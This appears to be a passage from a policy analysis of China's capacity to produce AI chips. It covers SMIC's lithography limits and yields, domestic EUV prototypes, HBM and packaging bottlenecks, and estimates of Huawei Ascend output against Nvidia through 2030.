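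Another method avoids much of the alignment problem. The foundry prints a line, coats its sides with a thin film and removes the line, leaving two narrow walls that serve as the pattern for etching. Doing this once reduces an 80 nm pitch to 40 nm, and doing it twice reduces it to 20 nm. The foundry still needs more exposures to cut the long parallel lines into useful pieces.

SMIC has pushed these methods a long way. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030, a phone processor made with SMIC's newest process, N+3, and found that its finest wires had a pitch of 32.5 nm. Halving an 80 nm pitch once would only bring it down to 40 nm. An EUV machine can in principle print a 32.5 nm pitch in one exposure.

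Every extra pass takes time and money, because the foundry has to coat, expose, etch, clean and measure the wafer again. A layer that needs three exposures also occupies a lithography machine for three times as long. SMIC therefore needs more lithography machines for the same output, and those are the hardest machines for China to replace.

The extra passes also ruin more chips. In *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, Kwang and Lee interview the economist Samirul Ariff Othman, who says that using DUV instead of EUV causes alignment errors and defects. If each pass spoiled 1% of the chips, twenty extra passes would spoil 18% of them. Intel had this problem with its 10 nm process, which used only DUV. The process reached volume production in 2019, about three years late, and Intel's chief executive blamed the defects on the number of passes.

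### What SMIC's best process can do

N+3 fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips, fits about 224 million, Epoch AI reports. Higher density allows more arithmetic units in the same area, and smaller transistors generally use less energy per operation.

SMIC's N+3 process is closer to N6, an older TSMC process with about 108 million transistors per square millimetre, according to Notebookcheck. TSMC began volume production of N6 in 2020, and the first phone with an N+3 processor went on sale in late 2025, so SMIC reached this density about five years after TSMC.

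SMIC appears to have made little progress on N+3's transistors, whose basic geometry has hardly changed since the previous process, according to Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography*. Some headlines made N+3 look far more advanced because its finest wires are closer together than the 36 nm pitch that Intel uses in much of Panther Lake, a processor made with its latest process, 18A. But wire pitch is only one determinant of density, and 18A also supports a pitch of about 32 nm, according to Tom's Hardware.

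TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* also measured N+3 and found it well short of commercial 5 nm processes. 3DTested reported that Rajesh Krishnamurthy, an analyst at TechInsights, expected "significant yield challenges" because of the closely spaced wires. SMIC doesn't publish its yields, so outsiders can't check how serious the problem is.

SMIC plans two further processes, N+4 and N+5. Epoch AI expects N+4 to increase density by about 20% and thinks SMIC will be unable to go beyond the equivalent of 5 nm before the end of the decade. DUV could in theory go further, but it would need more passes and cost more. TSMC aims to produce 1.6 nm-class chips by 2028 and 1.4 nm-class chips by 2029, which would keep its density at roughly twice SMIC's.

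### Why large chips are harder than phone chips

A factory that can make a good phone processor may still struggle with an AI chip, because an AI chip is much larger. Dust and small errors leave defects scattered over a wafer. The bigger each die (a single piece of silicon cut from the wafer), the more likely it is to contain one. The simplest model of yield, the share of dies that work, is

Y = exp(−D × A)

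where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die in square centimetres. The model assumes that defects fall at random and that a single one ruins a die.

Huawei's 2025 flagship, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each. (The logic die does the calculation, as opposed to the memory.) In the Ascend 950, Huawei reduced them to about 400 mm² each. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, an illustrative figure, the yields are

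- 665 mm²: exp(−0.2 × 6.65) ≈ 26%
- 400 mm²: exp(−0.2 × 4.00) ≈ 45%

A standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 80 of the older, larger dies or 143 of the newer, smaller ones. About 21 of the larger dies or 64 of the smaller ones would work, enough to make ten of the 910C or 32 of the 950. The total area of working silicon would also be 1.8 times as large with the smaller dies.

This is probably why Huawei shrank them. TSMC made many of the 910C's logic dies with a mature process, but the 950 depends much more on SMIC. Huawei has not given its reason, so Epoch AI infers it from this greater reliance on SMIC.

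The table shows how much depends on the defect rate. The smallest die is about the size of Huawei's recent phone processors.

| Defects per cm² | Yield at 120 mm² | Yield at 400 mm² | Yield at 665 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89% | 67% | 51% |
| 0.2 | 79% | 45% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 14% | 4% |

At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, a foundry could make phone chips at a tolerable cost but would throw away almost all its large AI dies. Actual yields can be higher than the formula's estimate because chip designers, including Nvidia, add spare arithmetic units and switch off the faulty ones.

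### Can China build its own lithography machines?

SMIC's advanced production lines rely on DUV machines that ASML sold to China before governments tightened export rules. ASML's engineers help install the machines and regularly maintain them, and without that support the machines are of little use, according to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*. A coalition could withdraw the support, so China has a strong reason to build its own machines.

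China now makes its own immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking machines, in small numbers. In July 2026, The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* identified the maker as Shanghai Aishengna, a little-known state-owned company. The company planned to produce about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC and the memory maker CXMT. The anonymous source said the machines needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's.

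*Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares the five machines with ASML's 130 a year. Chinese companies do much better with the tools that etch wafers and deposit material on them. The research firm Bernstein expects domestic suppliers to raise their share of China's chipmaking equipment market from 28% in 2026 to 52% in 2028, according to Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV* ("China unveils the 'heart' of an EUV lithography machine"). Lithography machines are the hardest equipment to replace, so the overall share could rise quickly while SMIC's most advanced lines still depend on ASML.

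EUV is much more difficult. The machine fires a laser at molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning the tin into a plasma at about 200,000 °C that gives off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, and less than 3% is left after ten of them, so the source has to be very powerful.

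The mirrors must also be so smooth that if one were the size of the Earth, its biggest bump would be as high as a toy car, according to heise online. Even ASML has only one supplier for some of them, Zeiss in Germany. Soha reports that a complete machine has hundreds of thousands of parts from more than 800 suppliers, and a rival has to make all the parts work together for long periods.

ASML says that it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China. But Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, had helped to reverse-engineer the company's machines. The team used components from older ASML machines and from the second-hand market, and Huawei coordinated the companies and institutes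 involved.

The prototype generated EUV light but had not produced a working chip. It filled almost a whole factory floor. It was also crude compared with ASML's machines, largely because the researchers couldn't get optics as good as Zeiss's. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Reuters relied mainly on two anonymous sources, and Chinese officials did not comment.

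ASML's history suggests that China would still be far from mass production after making a first chip. ASML had a working prototype in 2001 and installed machines at research partners from 2006, but its customers didn't begin commercial production until 2018 and 2019. China has the advantage of knowing that the technology works, and former ASML engineers know much about how it works. But while salvaged parts can complete one prototype, China must learn to make those parts in quantity to equip an industry.

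A Chinese start-up, Langdao Silex, also showed a prototype EUV light source in autumn 2026. It produces 15 watts and 90% of its components are Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. ASML has used 250-watt sources in mass production since 2018 and is aiming for 1,000 watts. Each wafer needs a certain dose of light, so a machine with a 15-watt source would take about 17 times as long to expose one as a machine with a 250-watt source. Langdao expects to bring a light source, but not a whole machine, to market in three to five years.

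Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul suspects that announcements of Chinese progress are partly meant to persuade Washington that its export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University adds that state-backed projects have to show results to attract funding. These motives are a good reason to discount the publicity about Langdao, but they apply less to the Shenzhen prototype, which the government tried to keep secret.

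### Memory

A processor sits idle when memory cannot supply data fast enough. To write each word of an answer, AI chips have to reread many of the model's weights from memory. Two versions of Huawei's Ascend 950 have the same logic dies but different memory. The 950DT can read its entire 144 GB in 36 milliseconds, while the 950PR takes 80 milliseconds to read 128 GB. Huawei intends the 950DT for training, which also needs fast memory.

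HBM is fast because its thin memory dies are stacked and connected by thousands of tiny vertical wires. The stack sits very close to the processor, which leaves room for far more connections than on an ordinary circuit board. To make a stack, the factory needs good memory dies, which it must grind extremely thin and bond without damage. If each layer bonds successfully 99% of the time, 89% of twelve-layer stacks will work, but at 95% only 54% will.

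The United States has restricted sales of HBM to China since December 2024. CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory, is expanding its production but remains about two generations behind, according to Epoch AI. The market leaders, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, use EUV machines to make their memory dies, but CXMT has to make its dies without them.

HBM was therefore the main limit on Huawei's production in 2026. Huawei stretched its supply by giving the 950PR slower memory, probably similar to the kind in phones. It used the chip mainly for processing prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic but requires moving less data to and from memory than generating answers does. Huawei also used up foreign HBM from its stockpile.

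CXMT is expanding its HBM production. SemiAnalysis estimates that it devoted 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and will devote 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 Huawei's main constraint will have started to shift from HBM supply to the weaker performance of its processors. It also reports that Huawei's plans for its 2028 chip assume much faster HBM than its suppliers have delivered so far.

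### Packaging

A lithography machine can expose only about 850 mm² at a time, which limits the size of a single die. To build a bigger processor, a packaging plant places several dies side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon with very fine wiring that links the dies to each other and to the HBM. TSMC's version, CoWoS, dominates the market. Nvidia's Blackwell chips combine two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM.

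If any of these parts fails during assembly, the whole package can be ruined. A plant that attaches ten parts, with each attachment succeeding 99% of the time, loses about one package in ten. Each loss is expensive because all ten parts have already been made. Larger packages are harder to make without faults, and TSMC plans packages of up to about 12,000 mm², or 14 times the single-exposure limit, by 2028.

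China is stronger in packaging than in fabrication. Its packaging companies, such as JCET, have worked for foreign chipmakers for decades, and export controls cover few of the tools they need. Huawei depends on these companies for its plan to quadruple the performance of its AI chips between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. If SMIC provides only 20% more transistor density, the remaining factor of 3.3 has to come mainly from larger dies or more dies in each package.

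### LogicFolding and other ways round the limit

Huawei also hopes to increase transistor density without finer lithography by stacking logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Two layers of ordinary transistors take up the same area as one, and a signal can travel a short distance between layers instead of a long way across the chip. Hybrid bonding joins the layers by connecting their copper pads directly, which allows far more connections than solder.

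The first such chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, went on sale in a phone in September 2026. Huawei says it has 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million in its predecessor, according to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟 9050 Pro 裸片显微照首曝* ("First die photograph of Huawei's first LogicFolding chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro"). The company also claims that it uses much less power at the same performance. Bernstein called the chip an underrated advance and estimated that it had cut Huawei's lag behind Apple in phone chips from about four years to three.

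Huawei calculates density by counting the transistors in both layers but the area of only one, so each layer averages 119 million transistors per square millimetre. The 155 million for the older chip can't be compared directly with the 113 million that outside analysts estimate for SMIC's N+3, because companies and analysts count transistors differently.

Photographs of the 9050 Pro show two dies of about 121 mm² each. The lower one contains mostly cache (small, fast memory) and circuits for communicating with the rest of the phone (Downing, 2026, *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*). Huawei has thus mainly moved memory under the processor, which is useful but easier than splitting the processor's calculating circuits between two layers.

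Stacking large AI dies will be harder still. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of dies are good at 137 mm², the size of an earlier Huawei phone processor, but the same defect rate leaves only 12% good at 800 mm². If the factory bonds whole wafers together, some good dies will be paired with bad ones, so about half of the small stacks would work but fewer than 2% of the large ones. Testing each die first would avoid most of that loss, but the factory would then have to position every die separately. An AI chip also gives off hundreds of watts of heat, compared with about ten for a phone chip, and heat from the lower layer has to pass through the upper one.

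Huawei plans to use LogicFolding in AI chips from about 2030, beginning with the Ascend 990. It wants its phone chips to reach the equivalent of 1.4 nm density in 2031, which may require three or more layers. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic in 2028, with 1.6 nm-class transistors. LogicFolding may therefore make Chinese chips much better without closing the gap with foreign ones, since foreign companies can stack their denser dies too.

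For now, Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its SuperPoD system, due in late 2026, is designed to join up to 8,192 chips through a fast network, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. The chip counts overstate Huawei's advantage, because every chip in Nvidia's rack can exchange data with every other at full speed, while distant chips in the SuperPoD share connections. Huawei has not published measurements that would show how well the system performs despite this. But a state trying to break a ban might accept a slow system that uses a lot of power, as long as it could finish the training run.

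### How far should anyone trust the forecasts?

China's critics have underestimated SMIC before. In October 2022, the United States restricted equipment sales to Chinese factories making logic chips at 14 or 16 nm and below, but SMIC had already shipped a 7 nm chip that summer. A year later, Huawei put a more advanced 7 nm processor into a popular phone, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, told Congress there was no evidence China could make such chips "at scale". SMIC has since developed a manufacturing process called N+3, which places wires closer together than TSMC ever did with DUV lithography alone.

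Forecasts about EUV may have the same weakness. In April 2025, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. According to Reuters, the Shenzhen prototype was already producing EUV light by then. Fouquet may still be right about production machines, but his estimate would have been wrong for a prototype.

Chinese promises have often been too optimistic. SMEE, a state-backed maker of lithography machines, was supposed to deliver an immersion DUV machine around 2021, but China did not start series production of such machines until 2026. Ahn told Jo that he had not yet heard of an earlier, much-publicised Chinese DUV machine being used in mass production.

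Outsiders have underestimated what Chinese engineers could do with imported machines, and Chinese announcements have been too optimistic about how soon domestic machines could replace them. This is a reason to expect more surprises from SMIC and Huawei before 2030, but to be more sceptical of early dates for mass production with Chinese EUV machines.

### What "cannot easily build" means

China can build AI chips, but its limits depend on which chips, how many and by when. SMIC's most advanced chips have about half the transistor density of TSMC's, and that gap will probably last until at least 2030. A domestic EUV machine could change that, but if it produces its first working chips between 2028 and 2030, large-scale production is unlikely before the mid-2030s. This estimate assumes that China takes about six years to go from first chips to mass production, half as long as ASML took to go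 from its first research installations to commercial use. A faster programme might save a few years.

China's volume problem may ease sooner. Low yields and slow production lines limit the supply of logic dies, and the shortage of HBM limits how many Huawei can turn into finished chips. China can reduce both problems without EUV. CXMT can build more HBM capacity, SMIC can reduce its defect rate, and Aishengna can make more DUV machines. China could therefore produce many more AI chips by 2030 and still be years behind in quality.

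If a ban sets a low ceiling, even a small output of chips matters. A hundred H100s could break a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP within ten months, and 200 Ascend 950s are as fast on paper. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, seven wafers would provide enough logic dies for those 200 Ascends, before losses in packaging. To break a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP in the same time, China would need more than 6,000 wafers and enough HBM for 200,000 Ascends.

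## How many AI chips can China produce?

China already makes far more than 200,000 Huawei Ascend chips a year. Epoch AI estimates in its 2026 study of Huawei's plans that the company will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much slower, so their combined computing power is less than 4% of Nvidia's. Around 40% of Huawei's computing power depends on foreign memory that the company stockpiled or obtained from smugglers, and the stockpile is nearly gone.

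### Counting chips by their memory

Huawei says little about its production, so Epoch AI infers it from the supply of memory, the scarcest part. It estimates how much memory Huawei can get from each source, decides which Ascend model that memory would fit, and calculates how many chips it could supply. It converts the chips to H100-equivalents by dividing their peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second. The older Ascend 910C has no built-in support for 8-bit numbers, so Epoch AI compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's.

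An Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 0.51 of an H100. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) gives the 910C's 16-bit speed as 752 trillion operations a second, or 0.76 of an H100. The 910C is older but counts for more, partly because its logic dies are much larger. The table multiplies Epoch AI's chip counts by these two ratios.

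| Ascend model | Source of its memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 | 327,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | about 870,000 |

Epoch AI's own total for Huawei is 880,000 H100-equivalents, probably because it uses a slightly higher speed for the 910C. It estimates Nvidia's output at 23 million. The gap is large because Nvidia makes four times as many chips, and its average 2026 chip is worth almost four H100s, while the average Ascend is worth about 0.6. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's range, Huawei's share is at most 6%.

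Chips with Chinese HBM provide only about a seventh of Huawei's total, or 0.5% of Nvidia's output.

Huawei's revenue offers a rough check on the number of chips. The company expected about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. For 1.5 million chips, the 2026 figure works out to $8,000 each. The 2025 figure works out to about $9,400 each for the 800,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates for that year. A lower average makes sense if half the chips in 2026 have cheaper memory, but the same revenue could come from fewer chips at higher prices.

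The 750,000 figure for the 950PR is a production target, and Huawei may miss it. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, while TSMC takes about three for similar chips. A chip finished in December therefore entered production around April, so Huawei has little room to make up a shortfall late in the year.

### Foreign dies and stockpiled memory

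Huawei's AI chip output in 2024 and 2025 is a poor measure of what Chinese factories can produce, because Huawei used a shell company to get logic dies from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, in breach of US export controls. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the total at more than 2.9 million dies.

They estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, which each contain one of these dies. They expected it to ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs, which each contain two. The chips from both years would contain roughly 2 million dies. TSMC's supply could have covered all of them, even if Huawei lost one package in five during assembly.

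It probably did not cover all of them, because SMIC was also making Ascend dies by then. Patel and colleagues think SMIC was making them in large numbers, but McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, raises the possibility that SMIC made few or none of the 910 series. The 950 is a better test of Chinese manufacturing because SMIC makes it.

Chinese buyers got the memory by rushing to order it before US restrictions took full effect. The United States announced the restrictions on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung alone shipped 7 million stacks to China between the announcement and the deadline. In total, Chinese buyers acquired about 13 million foreign stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each.

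Epoch AI estimates how much of this Huawei had left at the start of 2026. It assumes that each stack holds 16 GB, that Huawei got 80% of them and that a fifth of its packages fail:

- Huawei's share: 13 million × 16 GB × 0.8 ≈ 166 million GB
- used by the end of 2025: (300,000 910Bs × 64 GB + 610,000 910Cs × 128 GB) / 0.8 ≈ 122 million GB
- left over: about 45 million GB, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs

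Smuggled HBM replaced some of the stockpile in 2025 and so saved enough for another 150,000 chips. That gives the 430,000 in the table.

The smuggling estimate is the weakest number in the study. Epoch AI treats any published revenue above the usual level at two distributors of Samsung memory as sales of smuggled HBM, then converts it to gigabytes at $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative. Patel and colleagues report that the distributors supplied China with HBM attached to chips that did not work. They believed this trade had stopped after they exposed it, but that other routes might exist.

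Chinese chipmakers were still looking for HBM through unofficial channels in autumn 2026, sometimes paying several times the normal price, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. These prices suggest that smuggling supplies far less than Chinese companies want.

### How far do other estimates differ?

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei would make only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascends in 2026, a fifth of Epoch AI's figure or less. They expected CXMT to produce about 2 million stacks of HBM and stocks of foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025. Their forecast is close to Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 for chips with Chinese HBM. Most of the difference between the two totals comes from the 950PR. Patel and colleagues left out chips with slower memory because they thought it unsuitable for training leading models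 or running them on a large scale.

McGuire's main estimate for 2026 is one million chips, and his high estimate is two million. He doubles both for 2027. In his high scenario, Huawei's computing power falls from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's chips improve much faster. McGuire argues for keeping US export controls, which gives him a reason to play down Huawei's output. But even his high scenario, which has half a million more chips than Epoch AI's estimate, leaves Huawei far behind Nvidia.

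Estimates for 2025 varied even more. In June of that year, the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips, a quarter of what Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis estimate for Huawei alone. Outsiders will probably find it harder to settle such disagreements in future. American Affairs reports that Beijing has put TechInsights, which takes chips apart to find out who made them, on its list of unreliable entities.

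News reports from late 2026 cast doubt on Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM. No Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. Epoch AI assumes some supply from XMC, a smaller chipmaker in Wuhan, but nobody has confirmed that XMC's HBM line is producing anything. CXMT planned to start limited production of HBM3E, the generation before the newest, by the end of the year. The Standard reported that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's output was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. At those yields, CXMT needs two to three and a half times as many wafers as SK Hynix to make the same amount of memory.

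If Huawei received no Chinese HBM in 2026, its total would fall by about 120,000 H100-equivalents, to roughly 760,000. That would not change the comparison with Nvidia much, but it would weaken forecasts that depend on Chinese HBM growing quickly.

Sources also disagree about the memory in the 950PR. Tom's Hardware describes a Huawei card with this chip as carrying 112 GB of HBM. Epoch AI thinks the memory is a slower type, because in a purported photograph it sits too far from the logic dies for HBM. Huawei calls the memory its own HBM design but does not say who makes it. If Epoch AI is wrong, Huawei has a large source of HBM that the study does not include.

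### Does SMIC have enough capacity?

SMIC's output of logic dies seems to limit chip production much less than memory does. Patel and colleagues estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. At the previous section's illustrative rate of 0.2 defects per square centimetre, one wafer yields enough dies for 32 Ascend 950s. The 1.07 million 950s in the table would need about 2,800 wafers a month, or 5% of that capacity. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, they would need about 15%.

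This is why Patel and colleagues thought that China could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM. They assumed that SMIC would use all of its advanced capacity for Ascends, but it also makes phone processors and chips for Huawei's rivals. However, capacity is growing. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC wants to reach 100,000 advanced wafers a month within about two years and 500,000 by 2030, and Huawei is adding factories of its own.

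### The outlook to 2030

The next table brings together Epoch AI's scenarios for Huawei. The second row comes from the calculation above.

| Year | Memory supply | Huawei's output in H100-equivalents | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | All sources | 880,000 | Less than 4% |
| 2026 | Chinese HBM only | about 120,000 | 0.5% |
| 2028 | Chinese HBM only | just under 1 million | 1% |
| 2028 | Chinese HBM plus ten times as much from smugglers | about 11 million | 11% |
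| 2030 | Optimistic growth in Chinese HBM | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

Huawei's output of AI chips using only Chinese HBM grows about eightfold between 2026 and 2028. But the 2028 total is barely higher than its 2026 output using HBM from all sources, because the additional Chinese HBM mostly replaces the foreign stockpile.

For its 2028 estimate, Epoch AI starts with SemiAnalysis's forecast of how many wafers CXMT will use for HBM. It assumes that Huawei will get 65% of the resulting memory, down from 75% in 2026, because other Chinese chip designers will compete for it. It also allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an Ascend chip.

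The estimate of a million chips in 2028 is low in that it leaves out chips made with smuggled HBM and all chips with slower memory. Chips with slower memory make up half of Huawei's units in 2026. Huawei's published plans to 2029 include no further chips of this kind, but it could change those plans if HBM stays scarce. The estimate could be too high if CXMT's yields stay poor, or if packaging or logic dies limit Huawei's production before HBM does.

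In the smuggling scenario, Huawei would have to buy more than $40 billion worth of HBM in one year, even at a low price. Epoch AI calls this implausible, but includes the scenario to show that even smuggling on that scale would leave Huawei at about a ninth of Nvidia's output.

Epoch AI's figure for 2030 is much rougher. It assumes that Chinese factories will process 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of that year and use 30% of them for HBM, which would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Some analysts expect a total of 1.4 million memory wafers a month, and Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, by far the largest producer, to reach 490,000. Epoch AI also had to guess the specifications of the Ascend 980, which Huawei has not published. At the speed it assumes, each 980 would be worth about four H100s, so Huawei would need to make 3 to 4.5 million 980s. Even if it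 did, its share of the 2030 market would probably be smaller than the figure implies, because the figure compares Huawei's output with Nvidia's from two years earlier.

Futurum's *Escape Velocity*, a consultancy's analysis, is more optimistic about Chinese memory and calls the gap in HBM "one cycle, not one decade". It puts CXMT's shipments of an HBM3E equivalent in 2026 and its plans for the successor, HBM4, in 2027. But one of The Standard's sources said CXMT's version of HBM3E performed more like the older HBM3 in tests. CXMT had also not managed to produce it cheaply in large numbers by late 2026.

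### Why more memory would not be enough

Epoch AI splits the gap with Nvidia into the amount of usable HBM that each company has and the computing power it gets from each gigabyte. Counting only Chinese HBM for Huawei:

- 2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200
- 2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Nvidia has 73 times as much HBM in 2026 but only 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese production grows. Meanwhile, its lead in computing power per gigabyte rises from 2.7 to 9 times. The ninefold estimate is less certain, because Nvidia had not settled the memory of its Rubin Ultra chip, and Epoch AI's model assumes that this chip makes up most of Nvidia's production in 2028. Even at the extremes of the study's ranges, Nvidia's output stays more than 20 times as large.

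Huawei could get more computing power per unit of memory by putting more logic in each chip. LogicFolding would help, but not before 2030. More logic per chip would also use more of SMIC's wafers, so wafer supply could become the bottleneck.

As with other packaging tools, export controls don't cover most of the machines Huawei needs to join two layers of logic. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of such machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. Controls do cover tools that deposit metal in the vertical connections, which matter more for three or more layers.

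In its first results with a folded phone chip, Huawei reports 41% lower power use and a 13% higher peak clock speed, but the two gains come from different settings. Huawei gets the power saving by lowering the voltage and slowing the chip down.

### Huawei's answer: bigger clusters and a faster schedule

Guo Ping, who chairs Huawei's supervisory board, told new employees in September 2026 that "we are closing the gap by innovating chip architectures", according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*.

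Later that month the company brought forward its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reported that a second version, the 960PR, is due in the third quarter, and the 980 in 2029. Huawei expects each generation to be about twice as fast as the last. But the company also admitted that it cannot make enough chips to meet demand (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). An earlier launch does not give Huawei any more memory, so it would increase the company's total computing power only if the 960 does more arithmetic per gigabyte of memory than the 950.

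Huawei also said its network would soon link up to 100,000 Ascends in a cluster. Its largest systems could support a million, and it had shipped more than 1,000 smaller ones to over 370 customers, according to The Indian Express's *China’s Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*. Huawei did not say how many chips the smaller systems contain. If each had 384, like Huawei's 2025 CloudMatrix system, they would contain at least 384,000 chips, which is believable given the company's output. A cluster of a million would use two-thirds of the Ascends in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026.

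Large clusters suit some kinds of work better than others because distant chips share connections, which are slower than the links between nearby chips. Many recent models contain a large number of "experts", parts of the network that each process only some of the words. A company can spread such a model's experts over hundreds of chips, so each chip stores less. The chips send each other only tiny messages, so the slower long-distance links matter less.

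The drawback is electricity. A CloudMatrix system draws nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system, Tom's Hardware reports.

Huawei also does better on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory. A 950DT has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100 but similar bandwidth. Measured by bandwidth, Huawei's output using Chinese HBM grows from the equivalent of 300,000 H100s in 2026 to 2.8 million in 2028, or from 1.4% to 3.2% of Nvidia's output. The 2028 share is about three times Huawei's share measured by arithmetic speed.

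DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia and use them to run its models, The Straits Times reported. That is half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and together they would match the arithmetic speed of about 81,000 H100s. Huawei has raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, blaming a shortage of components.

### Cambricon and the internet companies

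Chinese companies other than Huawei also produce AI chips. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese chip suppliers such as Huawei and Cambricon will take 56% of China's AI server market in 2026, up from 46% in 2025. TrendForce expects chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves to take another 23%, and foreign suppliers' share to fall from 34% to 21%.

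These shares do not show how many chips the others make. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power that China produces, which would put total Chinese output in 2026 at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

These companies all need the same scarce memory, which limits how much competition between them adds to China's total output. Cambricon and T-Head, Alibaba's chip division, have been testing CXMT's HBM3E and hope to use it in products in 2027, according to The Tribune's *China's CXMT starts small-scale HBM3E production to supply domestic AI chipmakers*. In Epoch AI's model for 2028, companies other than Huawei get 35% of CXMT's HBM. If they used it as efficiently as Huawei does, China's total output of AI chips with domestic HBM would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

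### Can Chinese chips train large models?

Chinese companies mostly use domestic chips to run models but still prefer Nvidia's for training. Blablová and Rahman found that, of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024, over 90% were trained on Western hardware. The first reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips was iFlytek's Spark 3.5, released in January 2024. A year later, iFlytek released Spark X1, a reasoning model also reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips. Huawei has trained models on its Ascend chips too, but the runs it has disclosed used only several thousand chips.

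The model DeepSeek failed to train on Ascends, as described in the previous section, was R2, the planned successor to R1. DeepSeek's next major release, V4, came out in April 2026 with software that lets it run well on Ascends. Alibaba and Tencent offered it to customers within hours. But V4's ability to run on Ascends doesn't show which chips it was trained on, and in September The Straits Times reported that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories still relied largely on Nvidia for training.

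Ascend chips fall further behind Nvidia's in practice than their specifications suggest. In DeepSeek's tests, the 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance, compared with 76% on paper. At that rate, the 430,000 910Cs in the 2026 estimate are equivalent to about 258,000 H100s instead of 327,000.

Some of these problems may ease. Huawei planned to release the 950DT, the training version of its 950 chip, only in the last quarter of 2026. The 950 also supports the way CUDA programs divide up their work, so code written for Nvidia chips should be easier to adapt. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that Chinese chips have begun to power some training runs.

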